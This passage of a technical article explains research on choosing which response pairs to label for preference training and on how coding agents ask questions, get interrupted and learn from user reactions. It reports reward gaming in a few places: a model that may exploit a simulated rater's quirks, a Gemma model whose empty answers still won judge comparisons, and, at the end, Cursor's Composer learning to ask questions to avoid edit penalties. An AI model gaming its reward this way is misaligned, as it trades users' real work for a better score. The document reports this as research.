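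Fresh outputs can make labelling harder. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, taking responses from newer versions of the model as it improved. The share of pairs that labellers rated as nearly equal rose sharply, because they increasingly had to choose between two good responses. Older outputs would have been easier to compare but less like what the model now produced.

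### Ten times fewer comparisons

Researchers at Google DeepMind measured how much fresh outputs and chosen pairs can save together. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of the language model Gemma with nine billion parameters on 200,000 prompts, and collected one comparison per prompt in batches of 64. Instead of people, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, and a random draw with the Bradley-Terry probability decided which one "won". They compared four ways of collecting and using these choices:

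| Regime | Responses compared | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | Once, after collecting all the choices |
| Periodic | Two from the most recently trained model | From scratch after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | A random two of 16 from the current model | A small update after every 64 choices |
| Online with chosen queries | The two of 16 whose comparison looks most informative | A small update after every 64 choices |

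Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. To choose among them, the system uses an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model. Each network predicts the probability that one response will beat the other, and the system requests a label for the pair whose predictions vary most.

This differs from asking about pairs that look evenly matched. One prompt in the experiment asked whether a comment was positive or negative, and two of the responses, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", mean the same thing. If all 100 networks put the probability at 0.5, the variance is zero and there is no reason to ask about the pair. Another pair was "positive" and "Neutral." If half the networks predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the average is also 0.5, but the variance is 0.16, and the answer will show which half was wrong.

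With fewer than 20,000 choices, the version with chosen queries matched offline learning with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with a million choices matching a billion offline. This projection extrapolates from curves fitted to each method's results. Each of the 200,000 prompts supplied one choice, so the offline curve was extended to about 5,000 times as many choices as the data contained.

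The measured gain also depends on the simulated rater, which both supplied the labels and judged the final test. That test compared the trained model's outputs with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. If the trained model had learned to exploit a quirk of the rater, that would have counted as an improvement.

### How much came from fresh outputs

Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and chosen queries with large gains. They plot the two separately, but the tenfold figure covers both together. Besides using fresh outputs, the online versions also differ from the offline version in which pairs they train on. They train the policy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, as well as on the pair that the rater compared, while the offline version trains it on random pairs.

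Earlier online learning methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every signal used to update the policy. Without this addition, a response's signal is p − 0.5, where p is the predicted probability that it beats its partner. If p is 0.8, the response gets +0.3 and its partner gets −0.3. Adding 0.05 would change these signals to +0.35 and −0.25.

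The main comparison doesn't show how periodic learning would do with smaller batches. The periodic learner gets its first new model after 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 it has compared only responses from the starting model, just as the offline learner has. A team that retrained after every 2,000 choices might get some of the online learner's gain. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic learning improves as the rounds get shorter, but that retraining from scratch each round then takes too much computing.

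Comparing the two online versions better isolates the effect of choosing queries. Both draw 16 responses from the current model, and they differ mainly in which two the rater compares. The version that chooses its queries also has a more complex final stage in its reward model, but that stage alone did not improve the other versions.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

A team can also choose pairs without interaction. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) generate many responses from the starting model, pick the pairs worth comparing, and then send those pairs to labellers. The result is a pre-labelled dataset designed for a particular model.

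Their rule weighs how precisely a set of comparisons would pin down each of the model's parameters against how much the model's performance depends on that parameter. They prove that, after n labels, the trained model's expected shortfall from the best possible one is proportional to

trace(I Σ⁻¹) / n.

Here Σ measures how much the chosen pairs reveal about each parameter, and I measures how much each parameter matters. Suppose one parameter is nine times as important as another, and each comparison is informative about only one of them. If half the labels go to each, the trace is 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. If three quarters go to the important one, it is 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, so the same result requires 20% fewer labels. Nobody knows the best parameters in advance, so Han and colleagues calculate I and Σ from the starting model instead.

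They tested this by using 175 comparisons to train GPT-2-large, an older language model, to write positive film reviews. Chosen pairs gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and staying close to the starting model than arbitrary pairs did. They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a chosen half of Anthropic HH, a public set of 160,800 human comparisons. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model won more often than one trained on an arbitrary half. In simpler simulations, comparing the responses the starting model was most likely to produce worked poorly. Choosing well can therefore save labels even when all the outputs already exist, but these experiments don't show a tenfold saving.

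### When random pairs do as well

Fresh outputs may already vary enough that choosing among them adds little. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested this with online DPO. DPO, short for Direct Preference Optimization, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's probability since the start of training as its score:

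score = β × log(probability now / probability at the start).

If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another, their scores are about +0.07 and −0.07. DPO puts the difference between these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write. Among those, it picked the pairs of responses with the largest gap in DPO score. Oh and colleagues compared it with random pairs from the same model, using the same number of labels. The learners had between 1.7 and seven billion parameters, and other models acted as the judges. These are four of the results, as the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting version:

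| Learner, judge and task | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5, following instructions | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini, harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork, harmlessness | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver, harmlessness | 54.9% | 75.9% |

The last result varied by about 20 percentage points between runs for both methods. On harmlessness, each method had the higher average for six of the twelve combinations of learner and judge. Choosing pairs took about 181 seconds per round of collection and training, compared with nine seconds for random pairs. The extra three minutes matter a lot when a model supplies the labels, but less when a team pays people to read long responses.

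Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs may protect a learner's general abilities, which some learners lost even as their win rates rose. After 500 training steps, one Gemma model gave empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, yet the judge still preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time. With that learner and judge, random pairs lowered accuracy on standard tests by almost ten percentage points on average, while chosen pairs left it unchanged. However, when a weaker judge was used to train Llama-3.2-3B to follow instructions, accuracy fell by about nine points with chosen pairs and rose by one with random pairs. With only three runs of each, it's hard to tell whether choosing pairs protects a model or the collapses happened by chance.

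### The case for large gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found a much larger benefit. For each prompt, they generated responses from 30 public language models of very different sizes. An ensemble of reward models predicted a score, with a margin of error, for each response, and a selection rule picked two responses. A large language model judged the pair, and the ensemble trained on the new labels before the next batch of 64 prompts.

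Two of their rules look for pairs with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the best plausible score of one response and the worst plausible score of the other. Suppose three responses have predicted scores of 4 ± 0.5, 3 ± 2 and 1 ± 0.2. The rule picks the second and third, because their gap could be as large as 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. DRTS draws random plausible scores for all the responses twice, then pairs the highest-scoring response from one draw with the lowest-scoring response from the other.

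Melikidze and colleagues used each resulting dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives the improvement on standard tests, where the maximum score is 1, and the judge's average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Pairs compared | Language model | Reward model | Rating of winner and loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 4.5 and 3.6 |
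| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 | 3.7 and 3.2 |
| Two likely winners | +0.023 | +0.224 | 4.9 and 4.6 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 | 4.8 and 2.0 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 | 4.7 and 2.1 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 | 4.5 and 2.9 |

For the language model, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps worked better than 60,000 random pairs. Much of the difference comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS still gained more than twice as much as random pairs did on the other three tests.

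The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to do as well as the full dataset did without active selection. The lead over random pairs may also be partly due to chance. When the researchers repeated their runs to measure variation, DRTS and DeltaUCB improved the reward model by an average of 0.277 and 0.282, about as much as random pairs did in the main experiment.

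The count of 5,000 to 10,000 excludes the large set of preferences used to train Skywork, the strong public reward model on which the ensemble was built. That earlier training let the ensemble detect a large gap before the judge had supplied any labels. A team working in a new field, such as a medical specialty, might have no such model to start from.

### The case for near-ties

Other researchers recommend almost the opposite. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model gains little from a comparison whose winner it can already predict, and that labels should go to close calls. Their rule scores each pair by the margin of error in its estimated gap, minus the size of the gap. A positive result means that the model doesn't yet know which response is better. For example:

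| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would select pair A for comparison, although its winner is already clear. Plain uncertainty sampling would select pair C, which has the smallest gap, while Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair B.

This matters a great deal in one of their examples, which has ten unrelated pairs, nine with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. A rule that reduces every margin of error equally needs on the order of 10/0.1² = 1,000 labels to identify all ten winners. Their rule needs on the order of 10 + 1/0.1² = 110, because it stops collecting labels for the nine easy pairs early. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

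Zhao and Jun tested the rule on the Anthropic HH comparisons, training a simple reward model on top of a fixed language model. The reward model predicted people's preferences more accurately with this rule than with any of five other methods, including random choice. Asking only about the closest pairs did poorly at first but caught up later. In a separate test with simulated preferences, that strategy did far worse than all the others because it kept choosing similar hard pairs, so the model learned little about the rest. Labelling a near-tie therefore helps only if the answer would reduce the model's uncertainty.

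### How label noise changes the answer

Near-ties also produce the noisiest labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the worse of two responses 12% of the time if their reward gap is 2, and 47.5% of the time if it is 0.1. By the formula for repeating questions to an unreliable teacher, identifying the better response takes over 200 times as many labels for the closer pair.

A reward model can still learn from a single noisy answer, because the same parameters determine the scores of many pairs. The information one label gives about the gap between two responses' scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is about 0.25 for the close pair and 0.10 for the clear one. The label for the clear pair usually confirms what the model already predicts, so on average it changes the model less.

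DPO instead uses the label directly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If the two responses are almost equally good, the label is nearly random, so the update is only slightly more likely to push the model in the right direction than in the wrong one. When there is a large gap in quality, the label is nearly always right, and the model learns to avoid a bad response.

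The last row of Melikidze and colleagues' table supports this explanation. For each pair, the researchers took one response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, and assumed, without asking a judge, that the larger model's response was better. These pairs produced the best language model in the table but by far the worst reward model. The benefit to the language model can't have come from a labeller's answers. The pairs worked as examples of good and bad writing, but they gave little information about what the judge preferred in other cases.

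### Do the studies conflict?

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate measuring preferences from training a policy. Zhao and Jun train only a reward model, so they need labels that resolve uncertainty about preferences. DPO uses each labelled pair for both purposes. Asghari and colleagues separate the two. Their system asks the rater about the pair on which the ensemble disagrees most, where it is least certain. After updating the reward model, it also trains the policy on a pair with a large gap in score, made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

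The source of the responses also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues chose the most uncertain pairs, they mostly got responses from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict. Even the winning responses averaged only 3.7 out of 5, so DPO taught the language model to imitate mediocre writing. Asghari and colleagues drew all 16 responses from the current policy, so selecting for uncertainty couldn't favor responses from another, weaker model.

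It is harder to explain why Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit, since they also looked for large gaps. One difference is that their responses all came from a single model and probably varied less in quality. Melikidze and colleagues found that performance fell substantially when they used only the 15 largest of their 30 models, while a mix of the five largest and five smallest remained competitive with the full set.

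The two methods also measured the gap differently. A response's DPO score depends on how much training has changed its probability, so every score starts at zero. All pairs then have a gap of zero, and the method has no basis for choosing among them. Later, it picks pairs whose scores have moved apart during training, but the responses in those pairs may not differ in quality. Melikidze and colleagues' predictions came from a reward model that could estimate quality from the beginning. No experiment has yet separated the effect of the better estimates from that of the more varied responses.

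The results of Oh and colleagues and those of Asghari and colleagues still conflict directly. Both groups compared chosen pairs with random pairs from the current model, but they used different selection rules and training methods, and Asghari and colleagues report that the versions they tried without a reward model were not competitive. Together, the two studies suggest that a team shouldn't expect a benefit from choosing pairs unless it has a good estimate of its own uncertainty. Without one, random pairs of fresh responses are a fairly safe default and take little effort to select.

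### Raters who answer at once

In the experiments by Asghari, Oh and Melikidze and their colleagues, models did all the rating, without delay or fatigue. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 means updating the model 313 times, which would take six years at the rate of one batch a week that Meta kept up for *Llama 2*. A company could go faster by having many labellers work at the same time, but it would then face the same problems with quality checks that OpenAI's researchers described in 2019.

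The simulated noise is also simpler than human error. Asghari and colleagues' rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it almost never gets an obvious pair wrong, whereas Christiano and colleagues assumed people sometimes would. The rater also doesn't represent several people with different standards. If an ensemble's predictions differ on a pair because the labellers disagree, more labels may not reduce the difference.

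People may also take longer to answer the questions that an active method picks. Suppose an ordinary comparison takes one minute. Labelling 200,000 random pairs then takes about 3,300 hours, and labelling 20,000 chosen pairs at the same speed takes about 330. If the chosen pairs are harder and take three minutes each, they take 1,000 hours in total, so a tenfold saving in labels becomes a little over a threefold saving in people's time.

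## Coding agents that ask questions and users who interrupt them

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs programs until it finishes a task or stops for help. Its user, unlike a paid rater, answers questions to get the work done and may be busy with something else when one arrives. The user can also interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks questions and how often users interrupt it. The study counts in turns, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

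Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often on harder tasks, but their rate rose more slowly, and on complex tasks the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. People with 750 sessions also let the agent act without approving each step over 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

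Claude sorted a sample of stops and interruptions by reason. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
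| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions supplied context or a correction. In at least 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to take over the next step or had changed the requirements, so the agent's work may have been fine. RLIF, which penalises a robot for every takeover, would penalise the agent for all of these interruptions.

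Usage records can't show whether a question was needed. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The records also leave out questions the agent should have asked but didn't, unless the user noticed and interrupted. To measure how much an answer helps, researchers have to run the same task with and without it.

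### How long an answer stays useful

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, did this with 84 tasks whose instructions lacked necessary information. Agents attempted each task with the full instructions, with the incomplete ones, and with the missing information supplied after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that a fully informed agent needed. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that information was missing.

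Each agent had three attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, for two sets of tasks. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

| Task and missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
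| Using software tools, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Using software tools, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Repairing code, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Repairing code, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On the tool tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between the 10% and 30% marks. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple bound:

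value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Suppose an answer at the start would have raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. Once half of the agent's actions depend on a guess about that information, an answer can add at most 20 points. A wrong guess about the goal affects nearly every later step, while a wrong guess about an input affects only the steps that use it.

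The paper's abstract states that any clarification after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than none. The code-repair results contradict this, since information about the goal raised success from 46% to 71% even when it came at the 90% mark. The bound assumes that agents can't undo their actions, but a coding agent can often rewrite a file. A late answer then leads to extra work rather than a failed task. In code repair, wasted actions rose from 0.7 when the information came at the 10% mark to 10.4 when it came at the 90% mark.

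The code-repair figures come from only 21 combinations of task and model for goals and 24 for inputs, so one more success raises them by four or five percentage points. A fully informed agent also needed only one action to finish some of the tasks. On those tasks all five moments coincide, which makes timing look less important than it is on long tasks.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask their own questions during office tasks at a simulated company, with 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asked at the best time. However, in the timed experiment on these tasks, information about the goal made little difference whenever it arrived. The success rate was 8% to 12% with it and 12% without it. The evidence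 that the models asked about goals too late therefore comes mainly from other kinds of task.

### Several agents and one person

Some users run several agents at once, so a question from one agent can delay the user's answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a developer with two coding agents. One asks which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and the other asks whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Such answers may already be in a developer's tests or issue history, so an agent could also look there.

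In the paper's model, each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, it can search for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and carry on searching or working while it waits, then withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. The model assigns a penalty to each search, notification and answer, and to each period in which a task remains unfinished.

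Let p be the probability that the answer is on record, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p α (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p (1 − α)^k).

Each failed search makes it more likely that the answer is not on record, so the next search is less likely to succeed. Suppose the answer is on record with probability p = 0.6, and a search finds a recorded answer with probability α = 0.5. In 100 such cases, the answer is on record in 60, and the first search finds it in 30, a success rate of 30%. Of the 70 remaining cases, 30 have an answer on record. The second search finds it in 15 of the 70, or 21%. Of the 55 cases then left, 15 have an answer on record, and the third search finds half of those, a success rate of 14%.

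Consider an agent that has no other work and has already submitted its question. While the person is away, another search is worthwhile if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

Here c is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, and a is the probability that the person is available in a given period. The expected wait for an answer is 1/a periods. If η and w are both 1 and a is 0.5, finding the answer saves η + w/a = 1 + 2 = 3. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance of success and saves 0.13 on average, so it is worthwhile if c is 0.1. After five failures, the next search saves only 0.07 on average, so the agent should wait for the person.

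An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner. Suppose the answer is on record half the time, one search always finds it if it is there, and the person is available half the time. With the costs in one of the paper's examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, so it needs the person in 50% of cases. An agent with one unit of other work should ask immediately and work while the person answers, or search if the person is away, so it needs the person in 75% of cases. Both agents behave optimally, so asking few questions is not a reliable sign of a well-designed agent.

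### Why agents can't be ranked one by one

A simple way to order waiting questions is to score each task on its own, for example by urgency, and answer the one with the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal. Their example has three agents with no other work and a person who is always available:

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that one search settles it |
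|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, which gives 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. While the person answers B, agent A searches and will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C. If the person answers A first, B will probably fail to find its answer, and then both B and C need the person. A score calculated separately for each task can't produce both orderings, because tasks A and B are the same in both cases.

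The paper's own method therefore calculates the lowest expected cost of each task alone, then adds the extra cost that each pair of tasks causes by sharing the person. Suppose two agents can do nothing without an answer, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a cost of 2.

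In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the average cost under this method was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than if agents always asked and the person answered the most urgent question first, 31% lower than with questions in random order, and 29% lower than if each agent searched once before asking.

Most of this saving came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. When each agent made that choice as if it were the only one asking the person, its costs were only about 1% higher than with full coordination. Coordination helped more in larger groups, saving 12% with 48 tasks.

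Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted person who answered correctly. When searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% on average if the person was available a quarter of the time, and made no difference if the person was always available. The 11% saving varied widely across the ten groups, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

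In the model, an agent never acts on a guess, so a late answer delays a task but doesn't undo any work. Coding agents do guess, and the model leaves out the wasted actions that Gulati and colleagues measured.

### A limit on the number of questions

A cruder way to protect the user's time is to cap the number of questions per task. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such interruption budgets on eight language models in customer service and online shopping. Another language model played the customer, who started with a general request and gave details only when asked. Once an agent had used up its budget, it had to continue without asking further questions.

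Zhang and colleagues also measured how much attention each question took:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

A language model scores each question on how easy it is to read (r, from 0 to 20) and how useful the answer is likely to be (v, from 0 to 10). Suppose two questions both have r = 16. One asks which size a shopper wants and has v = 9, which gives it a cost of 1.3. The other asks the shopper to confirm their only order and has v = 2, which gives it a cost of 2. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. In 75% of the judgments that weren't ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring.

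Without a limit, the agents earned an average reward of 49.4 out of 100. The budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Reward lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

The agents kept between 86% and 94% of their total reward, but they would have earned much of it without asking anything. Judging by these figures, unlimited questions added only about 14 points, and limiting the agents to one question removed half of that gain. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much the user minds being interrupted. Telling the agents to ask sparingly was less effective than a fixed limit and reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%.

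The models differed greatly in how much they gained from each question. In the telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. In another version of the system, the agent checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, which reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the same check made the agents perform slightly worse for the same demand on attention, because they couldn't tell which questions the user had already answered.

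In the shopping tasks, agents with no limit on questions still uncovered only 31% of the requirements the customer was holding back. Failing to ask necessary questions was a bigger problem there than asking unnecessary ones, and a budget doesn't fix that. A budget also doesn't control timing, so a coding agent could save its only question about the goal until it had written most of the code. Zhang and colleagues didn't test coding.

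### When an answer becomes a training label

An answer such as "use fiscal quarters" states what one user wants from one report. It becomes part of the text that the model reads during the task, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. The next user's agent starts without it, and shouldn't apply it if that user's company reports by calendar year. The answer becomes a training label only if a developer records it, along with the situation that prompted the question, and trains a model on it.

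An agent can also reuse corrections without further training. *TellOnce* (2026) tests coding agents that keep users' corrections in memory and apply them to later tasks. It simulates the users and compares them with 790 judgments by five real researchers. The simulator made a correction in 95% of the cases where a researcher would have, but it identified the researcher's preference in only 67%. Results with such users may therefore be better evidence of whether an agent can remember a correction than of whether it learns what real people want.

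In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), when a support worker edits a note written by the model, the system immediately adds the edit to the model's later prompts. It also stores the note before and after the edit as possible training data. It keeps only pairs that show a clear improvement, because some edits reflect one worker's taste or the needs of one case.

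The clearest published examples from coding train models on what people do with suggested code, rather than on their answers to questions. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the finished code of developers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. When the model suggests code at the cursor, the system saves the text before and after that point. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the code now between those two pieces of text becomes the label. If the model suggested multiplying price by quantity and the developer then subtracted a discount, the label is the line with the discount. Another language model shortens the code to what the developer needed at that moment, and another check removes faulty or unsafe examples.

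Users accepted 25.7% of suggestions from the starting model, which was trained on a fixed dataset. After five months of work on the new system, they accepted 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's own developers. The 50,000 examples in the main training set took no extra labelling time because the developers were writing the code anyway.

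However, the team also improved its filtering and its mix of examples during those months, so the gain didn't come only from the source of the labels. The comparison also doesn't show what annotators could have achieved by writing 50,000 examples for the same purpose. Once the team had collected its examples, it trained on them as a fixed dataset, so the benefit came from where the labels were collected and didn't require the model to learn while the developers worked.

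### Training on acceptances and rejections

The company behind the code editor Cursor updates its models much more often. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests the developer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the developer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

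0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The update rule needs on-policy data, so Cursor gives each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting its data took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Developers benefited because they saw far fewer suggestions they didn't want. A model can't learn to avoid unwanted suggestions directly from a dataset of good edits. GitHub similarly says of its own Copilot models that labelled examples show what a good edit looks like but not what makes one bad. It had another model grade the suggestions, so it didn't need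 users' rejections to identify bad edits.

### What users' reactions leave out

A user's acceptance is a weak sign of a suggestion's quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that aiming for a high acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Cursor's full reward also accounts for a suggestion's length.

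A rejection can be even harder to interpret. In an experiment described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counted as rejected if the developer didn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a developer who spent eleven seconds reading a long suggestion would have been recorded as rejecting it, whatever they thought of it. The same problem arises when a robot treats its teacher's silence as a judgment.

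Product design also affects these signals. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored, even though the model hadn't changed. Someone who looked only at dismissals could have concluded that the model had improved.

Finished code isn't always a good label either. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may leave in a quick workaround, which the model would then learn. Users can also make edits that conflict with the task. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests how coding agents cope when a simulated user makes such edits while the agent is working. It suggests training agents on helpful, incomplete and conflicting edits, so that they don't automatically accept or undo every edit.

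Training on users' reactions can also change how often an agent asks questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In one test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a lot of data. The company expects users to give feedback less often as agents work for longer without supervision, but to judge a finished piece of work each time they do.

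Composer's reward depended partly on its edits. A bad edit could lower the reward, but a question could not, so Composer learned to ask for clarification when an edit was risky. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. They want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but counting its questions could not have shown which were for the user's benefit and which only avoided a penalty.
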